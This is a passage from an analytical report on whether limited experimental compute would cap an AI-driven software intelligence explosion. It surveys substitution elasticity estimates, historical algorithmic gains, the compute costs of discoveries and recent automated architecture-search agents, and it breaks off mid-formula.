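When AI takes over a laboratory's research and the hardware stays fixed, the laboratory can do far more thinking but has no more chips for experiments. Whether Davidson and Houlden's r stays above 1 therefore depends on how far researchers who are smarter, faster or more numerous can make up for the experiments they can't run.

### What research compute is spent on

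Researchers can rarely work out by reasoning alone whether a change to a neural network will help, so they train a model with the change and look at the result. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that if an algorithm's benefit varies with the size of the model, researchers have to test it at several sizes. Companies also use compute to generate synthetic data and to train models that they never release.

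All this costs much more than the final training runs, which Epoch AI estimates took only about a tenth of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. The $5 billion figure comes from documents OpenAI showed investors that September, which relied on projections for the last months of the year. Epoch AI had to estimate the cost of the final runs itself. For GPT-4.5, the most expensive, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour, or about $400 million at the middle of those ranges. These numbers are rough, but even if the final runs cost twice Epoch AI's estimate, about four-fifths of the money would have gone to other work.

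Two much smaller Chinese companies show a similar pattern. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the final runs' share of this spending at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, using figures that the companies published when they went public. Chips tend to sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so experiments account for a smaller share of the computation than of the spending.

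The spending shows that companies find this work worth paying for, but not how well they would do with more researchers and the same chips. They may run so many experiments because they have no other way to learn what works, or because chips cost less than the extra staff needed to choose experiments more carefully.

### A formula for substitution

Economists often describe this kind of trade-off with a constant-elasticity production function. Let G be the pace of software progress, Z the compute available for experiments and L the research labour of people and AI together. Measure each relative to today, so that all three now equal 1. Then

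G = [w × Z^ρ + (1 − w) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where w is the weight of compute and ρ (rho) measures how easily one input can replace the other. It is related to the elasticity of substitution by

σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

If ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and a fixed supply of either input caps progress. As ρ approaches 0, σ approaches 1, the formula becomes Z^w × L^(1 − w), and the cap disappears. If ρ is positive, σ is above 1 and labour can replace compute even more easily.

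Suppose the weights are equal, compute stays fixed, ρ is −0.2 and labour rises tenfold. L^ρ is then 10^(−0.2), or about 0.63. The average of 0.63 and 1 is about 0.82, and raising that to the power −5 gives a pace 2.8 times today's. With unlimited labour, L^ρ falls to zero, the average is 0.5, and the pace is 32 times today's. The same calculation for other values gives:

| ρ | σ | Pace with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
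|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| Near 0 | Near 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No limit |

With ten times the labour, research would move at a similar pace whether ρ is −0.2 or 0, but with a million times the labour, it would move about 24 times as fast as today if ρ is −0.2 and 1,000 times as fast if ρ is 0. AI could therefore speed up a laboratory's research for some time without the laboratory learning whether the speedup has a limit.

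The ceiling also depends heavily on the weights. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill give compute about two-thirds of the weight, based on how OpenAI divides its spending. With ρ at −0.2, that lowers the ceiling from 32 to less than 8.

None of these figures allows for improvements getting harder to find. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, add that by putting the formula into Jones's growth model. They assume that AI can do everything a human researcher can and that the number of chips stays fixed. In terms of r, progress then accelerates without end under these conditions:

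- σ above 1: r must be above 1, as in the simpler model.
- σ equal to 1: r × (1 − w) must be above 1. With equal weights, r must be above 2, and if compute has two-thirds of the weight, r must be above 3.
- σ below 1: no value of r is enough, unless improvements get easier to find as software gets better.

Whitfill and Wu find that exception implausible because it would allow an explosion even with a fixed number of human researchers. The middle condition is also hard to meet. According to Chan and colleagues, Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Those values would be high enough if labour could easily replace compute. With equal weights and σ at 1, they would be too low unless gains in capability raise r as much as Davidson and Houlden think.

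### The argument from other industries

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett write that a software explosion would be about as likely as not if research needed only researchers. But they think research also needs data from experiments. They point out that, of the software fields they compared, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. That suggests experiments matter, though they accept that it doesn't show how well researchers could do without them.

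Their evidence comes from other industries. They doubt that a software explosion would get beyond a tenfold gain in efficiency because Oberfield and Raval estimated in 2014 that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7. They also note that programming libraries, coding tools and laboratory equipment have already automated a lot of research work without causing an explosion. They admit that all this evidence is of low quality and can't rule out a σ of 1 or more in AI research, but they treat an explosion driven by software alone as unlikely by default.

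In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calls the bottleneck one of the strongest objections to a software explosion, but doubts that estimates of σ from factories are a good guide to AI research. Economists often estimate σ where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas a software explosion would multiply labour by thousands or more. The estimates also reflect the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. And substitution usually looks easier over longer periods, perhaps because people eventually reorganise production around whatever has become plentiful. Factories may need years for this, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might do it in days or weeks.

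Davidson then lists ways to learn more from the same chips. Researchers could run smaller experiments and extrapolate from them, which has no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. They could also design and choose experiments better, stop unpromising ones early and make every part of the software more efficient. Or they could concentrate on improvements that need little compute, such as better software around a finished model. Since a company can use whichever of these methods works best, he argues that the objection succeeds only if compute limits all of them.

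These are good reasons not to rely on the manufacturing figure, but they don't yield a better one. Davidson estimates ρ by considering the maximum speed-up that different values would allow. If ρ were −0.4, even an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers would make progress only about six times as fast. He finds any maximum below ten times implausible, and settles on a ρ between −0.2 and 0.

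AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* were less optimistic, or at least less sure. They guessed that abundant AI labour would make progress between 2 and 20 times as fast. Assuming equal weights and practically unlimited labour, those guesses imply a ρ between −1 and about −0.23, entirely outside Davidson's range. If "abundant" instead means a thousand times today's labour, the guess of 20 implies a ρ of roughly −0.1, which is within his range.

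Davidson defines a software explosion as at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute in under a year without more hardware, and he puts the chance of one, despite the bottleneck, at 10% to 40%. If efficiency has recently been tripling each year, it would have to improve about ten times as fast on average. In the table, a thousand times today's labour is just enough for that pace when ρ is −0.2, assuming improvements don't get harder, but no amount of labour is enough when ρ is −0.4. So, as Davidson says himself, he and Epoch AI may not be far apart on how likely an explosion this large is. They differ more on whether compute would hold back its early stages.

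### What AI companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu tried to replace the manufacturing figure with one from AI companies, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method relies on the fact that chips have become much cheaper relative to researchers. A company that can easily replace researchers with compute should respond by buying far more compute per researcher, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions should keep the ratio the same. If companies minimize their costs, σ is the percentage rise in compute per employee when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute.

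The baseline estimate of σ is 2.58, which means that when wages double relative to the price of compute, companies use about six times as much compute per employee. If the formula still held far outside the range of the data, it would strongly favour a software explosion. With equal weights on labour and compute, and with compute fixed, a hundred times the labour would make progress about 35 times as fast.

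But the calculation assumes that a given amount of compute is equally useful however large the leading models are. Researchers who learned a lot about GPT-2 from a test may learn little from it about a model thousands of times larger. So Whitfill and Wu made a second estimate, replacing compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, measured as research compute divided by training compute. They estimate σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

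The two results differ because the price of compute fell while the price of a large experiment rose. As compute got cheaper, companies bought much more of it per employee, which makes compute look like an easy substitute for researchers. But the largest models grew faster than compute got cheaper, so an experiment at close to full size became more expensive relative to wages. Companies kept paying for these experiments instead of switching to more researchers, which makes the experiments look like a fixed requirement.

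Whitfill and Wu also varied the data and the calculations:

| Data used | σ if the input is compute | σ if the input is large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. That is true of the experiments column, but it overstates the similarity in the other one. The estimate from 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, so it could easily be below 1, and changing how they calculate compute prices puts the estimate below 1.

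The weakest part of the data is research compute. AI companies rarely publish it, so Whitfill and Wu assume that it was always a third of the compute used to train released models, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second calculation, which leaves only the number of employees to explain. A σ near zero therefore mostly shows that, for a given size of model, companies didn't employ fewer people when wages were high relative to the price of compute, which is weak evidence about what they can learn from an experiment.

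A reader of an earlier version, posted for comment, calculated that its method implied about $30 million of research compute for OpenAI over two years. The company had reportedly spent at least $1 billion in 2024 alone. Whitfill replied that an error of this kind doesn't affect the estimate of σ if it is unrelated to the relative price of labour and compute. That is correct, but the condition may not hold, because the share of compute that goes to research may well have changed as models grew and prices fell.

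Another reader doubted that the companies were spending efficiently. He guessed that extra researchers would do more for Anthropic than extra chips, although it spent more on chips. If companies can't hire good people fast enough, or if they get bulk discounts on chips, their spending doesn't show what they would choose at the listed prices. The headcounts include sales and operations staff, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites. The model also ignores differences in skill and speed, which are much of what advanced AI might add.

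In the earlier version, Whitfill and Wu said they would choose the second estimate if they had to, because adding the size of the largest models shouldn't have changed the answer so much if the first were right. They admitted that this reasoning was far from airtight, and the paper leaves the question open. It is still the usual reference for the bottleneck, and Chan and colleagues, Cunningham and colleagues, and Tadepalli all cited it for that in autumn 2026. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed and say it is unclear whether experiments have to grow with the largest training runs.

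### Why better algorithms might remove the ceiling

Better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. Suppose a discovery halves the compute needed both to train a model of a given ability and to run it. The laboratory can then run twice as many AI researchers, and twice as many experiments on models of that ability, on the same chips. In the formula, doubling both inputs doubles G, whatever the value of ρ. Research effort therefore grows as fast as software efficiency, and the condition for acceleration is r > 1 again, even if thinking can't replace experiments at all.

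Davidson made this argument in reply to Whitfill and Wu, and they accepted it for the version of their model based on compute. It is a stronger reply to the bottleneck than any claim about ρ, because Davidson accepts that experiments are essential and denies only that their number is fixed. But the argument works only if better algorithms reduce the compute needed for each experiment about as quickly as they reduce the compute needed to run each AI researcher. Experiments mostly involve training models rather than running them, and one reader expected the compute needed for experiments to fall more slowly, in which case that slower improvement would determine the pace of progress.

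The argument fails if experiments must be a fixed fraction of the size of the largest training run. If a company uses better algorithms to train a more capable model on the same chips, an experiment at 1% of the size of that training run still needs as much compute as before. In 2024, the $4.5 billion that OpenAI didn't spend on final runs would have paid for about 1,100 experiments at 1% of the estimated cost of GPT-4.5. That is an upper limit, since some of the money went to other things. More efficient algorithms alone wouldn't have raised that limit.

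Davidson gives two answers. Researchers might be able to learn from experiments that use a shrinking fraction of the largest run's compute, though this depends on how well small-scale results carry over to larger scales. A company could also stop enlarging its largest models for a time and use every efficiency gain to train equally capable models with less compute. This would produce AI researchers that need less compute before it produced much better ones.

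He adds that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run fewer experiments at close to full size now than it could ten years ago. If such experiments were the main constraint, he argues, algorithmic progress should have slowed. A reader replied that individual companies may have kept up. A company that once spent $1 million on a model and now spends $100 million can still set aside enough to run 500 experiments at a thousandth of the model's size. Far more people also worked on AI by the end of the decade, and they may have made up for any loss of experiments. In that case labour partly replaced experiments, which supports Davidson's conclusion but not his claim that the decline should have slowed progress.

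### The evidence since AlexNet

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt offers a different historical argument against a low ceiling. Since 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet helped start the deep learning boom, the compute available for AI experiments has grown about 100-million-fold. The number of people doing leading AI research has grown only 1,000- to 10,000-fold, or perhaps 100-fold after allowing for differences in quality and for people getting in each other's way. If researchers and compute were poor substitutes, such unequal growth should mean that either compute is almost useless now or researchers were almost useless in 2012.

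If ρ is −0.4, and 1% more labour and 1% more compute now speed up progress equally, the formula implies that extra researchers would have made almost no difference in 2012. Compute was then a hundred-millionth of today's level and labour a hundredth, so compute would have accounted for 99.6% of the effect of expanding both inputs by the same percentage. Hiring 10% more researchers would have made progress only about 0.04% faster. But Greenblatt finds it obvious that extra researchers would have been useful even when compute was much scarcer.

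He also notes that if compute and researchers were poor substitutes, AI companies should have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as chips got cheaper, but that share has grown. One reply was that chip prices fell by many factors of ten over the same period, so you'd expect compute per researcher to rise a lot unless the two were needed in fixed proportions. We can therefore learn little from the change in this ratio without comparing it with the change in prices, a comparison Whitfill and Wu later made.

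Davidson found the argument convincing against the simple formula and became more confident that ρ is above −0.2. But he thought it much weaker if the scarce input is large experiments. The number of large experiments a laboratory can run has probably changed little since AlexNet, or fallen slightly, so neither input has outgrown the other by much. Treating large experiments as the scarce input also explains why companies spend more and more on compute, since they need more just to run the same number of experiments.

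Greenblatt wasn't persuaded that experiments have to keep growing with the largest models. He argued that companies want a given level of ability at whatever scale it takes, and that they can search through very many designs at small scale. He also imagined a company with OpenAI's chips whose researchers think ten times more slowly, and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. He guessed that it would make progress perhaps ten times more slowly. If so, a company whose staff all thought ten times faster and matched OpenAI's best should make progress perhaps ten times faster than OpenAI, since it would be surprising if the benefits of better researchers ended exactly at the current human level.

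Davidson considers this probably the strongest argument against a fixed need for large experiments. A defender of that need could answer that the slow researchers would already have more compute than they could use, whereas real researchers keep asking for more. On that view, today's laboratories are close to the point where compute becomes the main limit, so slower staff would reduce their progress a lot and faster staff would increase it much less. It would be a coincidence for laboratories to be near that point now, but their demand for compute is some evidence that they are. Davidson still finds it hard to believe that extra compute would be worthless to the slow company, which could use it to test designs automatically.

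The limit could also be time rather than the number of chips. If each experiment has to build on the last and takes at least, say, a day, then a laboratory can complete at most 365 steps a year, however many experiments it runs in parallel. The growth of compute since AlexNet isn't evidence against this kind of limit. Davidson expects the limit to matter somewhat, but doubts that it would prevent a tenfold speed-up.

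### Testing substitution directly

Ho and Whitfill think there is little more to learn from arguing over existing data, and they propose experiments instead. One would randomly assign researchers different compute budgets and measure how much each group improves an algorithm. Others would test how well methods that work in small training runs carry over to large ones, and distinguish gains due to better algorithms from gains due to better data. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials to measure σ.

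A trial of compute budgets could be quite informative. It is easy to cut a team's compute to a hundredth, and this changes the ratio of researchers to compute as much as multiplying the researchers by a hundred, which nobody can do. With equal weights, the team would work at about 10% of its normal pace if ρ were near 0, 6% if ρ were −0.2 and 2% if ρ were −1. The difference between 6% and 2% might show up even in a fairly noisy trial. Telling 10% from 6% would be harder, although Davidson expects the answer to lie in that range.

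No results from such a trial appear to be public. The closest is a test in *MLS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI can improve machine-learning methods. The test gave five AI agents a limited compute budget for five tasks in training language models, and let them decide which experiments to run and at what scale. The agents generally did worse than in simpler set-ups that gave them less choice. Only GPT-5.4 improved, and it used little of its budget, while Claude Opus 4.6 used a lot of its budget and still did worse.

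This counts against the idea that AI agents of early 2026 could save much compute by choosing experiments well. Newer models have since replaced both, and the result is only weak evidence about AI that matches the best human researchers, which is what Davidson has in mind. The test also didn't vary labour and compute separately, so it can't be used to estimate σ.

Even a well-run trial would leave out the largest models, where the bottleneck objection is strongest. Ho and Whitfill point out that checking whether a discovery works at the largest scale requires enough compute for a training run of that size, which only a few companies have. Researchers outside those companies could measure how well thinking replaces experiments only on small models.

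## Can better architectures be found with little compute?

AI companies train many small models mainly to choose a design for a larger one. Much of that design is the architecture, which is the layers of a neural network and how information passes between them. If a laboratory could find much better architectures by training only small models, a fixed stock of chips would limit a software explosion less. But if an architecture's quality shows only in a large model, every test uses a substantial part of the laboratory's compute.

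### How architecture search works

An automated search starts with a space of possible designs, defined by what the program may vary, such as the number of layers and the operation in each. A proposal method then picks a design. It may pick at random, modify the best designs so far or use a language model to suggest one. Finally, a test scores the design, usually by training the network and measuring its errors on new data.

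Testing designs takes most of the compute in an architecture search. A computer can list a million designs in seconds, but it may need hours or days to train one. Testing every design is infeasible even in a modest search space, because a network with 20 layers and five possible operations in each has about 95 trillion versions.

Researchers use small models as stand-ins for large ones. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 designs with 10^18 operations each. It then trains the best 100 with 10^19 each, the best ten with 10^20 each, and the winner with 10^21. Each round uses 10^21 operations, for a total of 4 × 10^21. Testing all 1,000 designs at the final size would take 250 times as much compute.

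This saving depends on small models ranking designs in roughly the same order as large ones. A design that performs badly at small scale but improves quickly with size drops out in the first round, before it can outperform the others. Choosing designs that do well only at small scale is also a common mistake. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, as saying that many improvements "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

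### What the early searches found

In 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google trained one neural network to design others. It proposed an image-recognition network, received a reward based on that network's accuracy, and adjusted its later proposals. The search trained 12,800 networks on 800 graphics chips over about four weeks, or nearly two chip-days per network. The networks were small and the pictures tiny, yet the best one only roughly matched the best human designs of the time.

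Later methods needed far less compute because designs shared weights, so each new candidate didn't have to be trained from scratch. But in 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar compared leading search methods with random choice. On one image task and one text task, picking designs at random and stopping the bad ones early did at least as well as ENAS, a leading method that learns which designs to propose. Random choice with shared weights did better still.

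If random picks do nearly as well as a clever search, most of the designs in the space must already be good. People had filled these spaces with parts they knew worked, so much of the ingenuity lay in choosing the space. That choice also limited what the search could find. Zoph and Le's program could combine convolution filters or rearrange the inside of a recurrent network, which reads text one word at a time. It could not have found the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, because the Transformer uses neither convolution nor recurrence.

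Language models loosen this limit, since they can propose any design that they can write as code. They don't make the test any cheaper.

### Where past gains came from

The history of language models shows how much small tests can miss. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions were responsible.

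The researchers began with ablations, in which they replaced one modern component of a small Transformer with an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. For most components, the increase was less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested, including the change from the older LSTM, a type of recurrent network, to the Transformer, reduced the compute needed 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate results would have given 21.7-fold. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. An old part may do more harm there than it did in the original, so changing one part at a time exaggerates its importance.

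The missing gains seem to come from scale. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both architectures at a range of sizes, the loss followed a simple rule, with C for training compute:

loss − 1.9 = a × C^(−α)

Here a is a constant, and 1.9 is the estimated error that no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α was 0.093 for a modern Transformer and 0.067 for an LSTM. Multiplying a Transformer's compute by 10 therefore reduces its loss as much as multiplying an LSTM's compute by about 24 (10^(0.093/0.067)). So the Transformer's advantage grows about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in its compute. The advantage was 7.9-fold at one level of loss and 29-fold at a lower one, and extrapolation gives about 77-fold at the scale of leading models in 2017.

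The second large gain came from changing the balance between model size and data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. For a hundredfold increase in compute, they recommended a model about 29 times larger and 3.5 times as much data. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that model size and data should each grow about tenfold. The two recipes give similar results at the scale Kaplan's team studied, but the difference grows as models get larger.

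At the compute of leading models in 2023, the extrapolated gains are:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of all the doublings |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| New balance of size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Other changes in the calculation | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. Most of the last row comes from a published estimate for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each word. Together, the newer components that the team tested within the Transformer saved only about a quarter of the compute.

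### Why this ties progress to growing compute

After a scale-dependent algorithm is invented, its measured benefit keeps rising for as long as companies build larger models. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern models that differ only in how much compute went into them. The models' efficiency rises by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but doesn't rise at all when measured against an ordinary modern Transformer. Part of what looks like a steady stream of discoveries may therefore come from using more chips with one old discovery, and that part of the progress would stop if the supply of chips stopped growing.

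Cunningham and colleagues took two of their estimates of yearly progress from this paper, 1.5-fold for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. Using figures from an earlier version of the paper, Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled about every seven months as training compute grew, but would have doubled only every thirteen months if training runs had stayed at 10^18 operations. Both comparisons suggest that holding compute fixed cuts the pace roughly in half. Even the slower pace comes mostly from the one-time switch to the Transformer.

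A cut of this size could determine whether a software explosion happens. Davidson and Houlden already allowed for the effect when they used image recognition data to lower r from 3 to 1.7. If they had instead used the ratio between 1.5-fold and 2.5-fold growth, they would have lowered r to about 1.3. With their last correction unchanged, the final value would drop from 1.2 to about 0.9, just below the threshold.

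The evidence for this cut is fragile, however. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the team ran the final experiments in three days on eight chips that were several years old. Epoch AI objects that the study extrapolates its results across about five orders of magnitude of compute, and that scale-dependence might itself change over that range. The team's own checks show that if the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, and the curves still matched the data at 10^16 operations, the total gain would range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes would still supply most of the gain.

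Better data may also explain some of the progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han combined model designs and training texts from different years between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10^19 operations per model. Newer designs and training methods made models 3.7 times as efficient, while newer data made them 12 times as efficient. The 3.7-fold gain works out to only about 1.24-fold a year at this scale. But Patel and Han point out that many design changes mattered because they kept very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that can't be seen in small models.

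Progress through data would help a laboratory with fixed hardware if automated researchers could test new data with little compute. Greenblatt expects that they could, by training small models on different texts and comparing the results. But results from small models may be misleading here too. Forethought cites a paper which finds that filtering out poor text helps when compute is scarce, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter.

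Scale-dependence could also favor an explosion. Forethought suggests that each new level of compute may make a new pool of algorithms useful. If growth in chips stopped at a very high level, AI researchers might find many algorithms that nobody could have used before. The past rate of discovery at 10^18 operations would then be a poor guide to what remains to be found at 10^27. This is possible, but nobody has measured how large the new pools are.

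### How much compute the discoveries needed

Even if an algorithm only helps large models, researchers may be able to discover it with a small one. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) reports how much compute researchers used to develop 36 innovations in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The totals include every training run in the paper that introduced each innovation. About half of the innovations could have been developed with no more total compute than it took to train GPT-2, or on hardware no more powerful than eight H100 chips. A quarter needed almost no training. Many of these were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so researchers could check that the results were still correct without training a model.

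For five of the innovations, we can put the cost beside the gain that Gundlach's team estimated:

| Innovation | Year | Operations used to develop it | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10^19 | 77-fold at the scale of 2017, 352-fold at that of 2023 |
| RMSNorm (a way to keep signals in the network at a steady size) | 2019 | 1.4 × 10^20 | 1.09-fold |
| SwiGLU (a change to the calculation inside each layer) | 2020 | 5.6 × 10^20 | 1.17-fold |
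| Rotary embedding (a way to mark the order of words) | 2021 | 1 × 10^20 | 1.44-fold |
| Chinchilla balance of size and data | 2022 | 1 × 10^23 | 3.7-fold at the scale of 2023 |

The most valuable discovery, the Transformer, took the least compute. An H100 running at full speed could do all the calculations for the original paper in about eleven hours. The Chinchilla result took more than 2,000 times as much compute because it required studying how models behave as they grow.

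Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, is less optimistic about finding improvements with little compute. His team at the University of Chicago distinguishes improvements that help at every scale from "compute-dependent" ones, which help small models little or even make them somewhat worse. On a model with 165 million parameters, three improvements of the first kind together gave a 3.5-fold gain. He credits compute-dependent improvements with 10- to 50-fold gains and perhaps 99% of all past progress.

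One of his examples is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs. Researchers first tried it in 2019 on small models that weren't short of memory, so its value wasn't obvious until models grew. The Transformer, his most important example, fits the description less well, because it was already about eight times as efficient as the LSTM in Gundlach's tiny models. If we extend the fitted curves downwards, the LSTM is ahead only below about 10^13 operations, which an H100 can do in roughly a hundredth of a second. The Transformer's benefit depends on scale, but a small test would have revealed it.

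Barnett's catalogue probably understates the compute that discovery took, because it leaves out failed experiments, the earlier research behind each idea and many of the later tests that showed it worked in large models. He points out that researchers could also have used less compute than they did, so the figures aren't a minimum either. The Transformer took little compute to test, but in 2017 it was one of many proposals, and a laboratory that wanted to be sure of finding it would have had to test the others too.

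The compute used to develop innovations has also grown, by about 2.5-fold a year among those that needed real training runs. Two architectural changes that DeepSeek introduced in 2024 took over 10^23 operations each, thousands of times as much as the Transformer did. If this trend continues, the typical innovation would need 10^24 operations by 2028. Barnett notes that this is still only a tenth to a hundredth of what the leading models of 2025 used.

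The largest training runs have grown faster still, so published research has been using a shrinking fraction of the compute those runs use. This is some evidence for Davidson's suggestion that laboratories can keep learning from relatively smaller experiments, but it isn't conclusive, because companies don't publish most of their full-scale checks.

### What AI agents have found

Since 2025, researchers have let language models run the whole search. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (2025) presents ASI-Arch, a system that proposes a design, writes the code, trains the model, analyses the result and uses what it finds in the next proposal. It searched for linear attention designs. In ordinary attention, a model compares every word with every other, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention keeps a running summary instead, so the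 computation grows only in proportion to the length.

ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments and produced 105 designs that its creators consider better than the best existing ones. The first version of the paper, titled *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, reported that the experiments took about 20,000 chip-hours, or about eleven each. It also claimed the first scaling law for scientific discovery, because the number of successful designs rose almost linearly with the compute used.

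This result is weaker than its name suggests. A straight line means that each new design takes as much compute to find as the last, whereas an explosion would need discoveries to take less compute or become more valuable. The count also doesn't show how much better the designs are or whether their advantages can be combined. If a hundred designs each beat the same baseline by 1%, combining them may improve on it by little more than 1%.

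Luck is another concern when a search runs so many tests. If none of the 1,773 designs had been a real improvement and each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 89 would still have looked like improvements. Luck is unlikely to explain all of ASI-Arch's results, since general rules drawn from its designs also improved three other families of linear-attention models, but the risk of false alarms is a good reason to want an independent replication. The system's creators also leave the designs' efficiency in practice to future work.

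*ASI-Evolve* (2026) applies a similar method to architectures, training data and training algorithms. For architectures, it began with about 150 notes drawn from 100 papers on efficient models, so human knowledge still shaped where it searched. It retested promising designs in models with about 340 million parameters, trained on a billion tokens. The best one beat DeltaNet, a standard design, by about one point, compared with 0.34 points for Mamba2, which the paper treats as the best human design.

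Each of those retests took about 2 × 10^18 operations. Training a leading model in 2025 took 10^25 to 10^26, enough for at least five million such tests. The tests therefore take little compute, but they are also far smaller than the training runs that matter most. They were short even for the size of the models, which saw about three tokens per parameter, while the Chinchilla study recommends around 20. Some designs may have done well because they learn quickly at the start. Researchers are still working on the same narrow problem, as the title of *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) shows.

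Other agents improve an existing training program instead of looking for a new architecture. In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, in which an agent edits the code for a small language model, trains it for five minutes on one chip and keeps the change if the loss falls. In about two days it tried roughly 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. The changes also helped a model with twice as many layers, together cutting the time needed to reach GPT-2's level by 11%, or a little more than half a percent per change. This is a useful gain for little compute, but the larger model was still tiny by current standards.

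AI models' small gains in the NanoGPT speedrun fit the same pattern. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with speeding up finished models than with finding better architectures, because architectures take more compute to check.

### Predicting large models from small ones

A fixed amount of compute would go much further if small training runs could reliably predict the results of large ones. A laboratory can train each design at several sizes and estimate how quickly it improves with size. If each model uses a tenth of the compute of the next larger one, three smaller runs add only 11% to the compute used for the largest. The laboratory can then keep a design that performs badly when small but improves quickly with size, which a search at a single small size would reject.

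Small errors in the slope cause larger errors in the prediction the further the trend is extrapolated. In the check by Gundlach's team, a 25% change in the gap between the exponents produced a 74-fold range of answers after about six factors of ten, or roughly a twofold range for each factor of ten. Extrapolating over a factor of only 100 would reduce the range to fourfold, but the test would then use 1% of the largest models' compute, so compute would again be a bottleneck.

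How much error a laboratory can accept depends on the size of the improvement it is looking for. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that companies often find improvements of about 1.2-fold, sometimes 2-fold and very occasionally 10-fold. With a fourfold range of error, a tenfold improvement would stand out but a 1.2-fold improvement would not, so a laboratory that relied on distant extrapolation might find the rare breakthroughs and miss most of the ordinary gains.

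Extrapolation can also go wrong in ways that are hard to notice at the time. Kaplan's advice about model size came from a careful study of small runs, but later researchers traced a mistake in it to the small size of the models, parameters left out of the count, and a training setting that should have changed with scale. Josephson thinks the leading laboratories reduce this risk by testing ideas on dozens or hundreds of H100s, a small number for them but more than most outside researchers can use.

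Better methods of prediction could greatly reduce the compute needed to test new designs. Suppose a laboratory can tolerate a fourfold range of uncertainty in its predictions, and this range doubles with each factor of ten in compute between the test and the final model. It must then test designs with at least a hundredth of the final compute. If AI researchers found a way to halve the error in the trend's slope, the laboratory could test with a ten-thousandth instead. That would cut the compute for this kind of experiment by 99%, provided that the trend kept its shape over the longer distance.

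## How close are algorithms to their limits?

When improvements to algorithms get harder to find, a laboratory can always double efficiency again with enough effort, unless the algorithms have reached a limit. At that limit, even millions of brilliant AI researchers could not make them more efficient. A software explosion therefore needs room for algorithms to improve as well as a high r.

### Ceilings and growth spurts

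The simplest limit is a chip's peak speed. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a training program runs at 50% of that speed, rewriting it to do the same calculation perfectly efficiently can at most make it twice as fast. A new algorithm that needs less calculation isn't subject to this limit.

Even a part with no ceiling of its own may not be able to improve the whole very much. Suppose a process has two necessary parts and its total cost is the sum of theirs. With A₁ and A₂ for the efficiency of the parts, and A for the efficiency of the whole,

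1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

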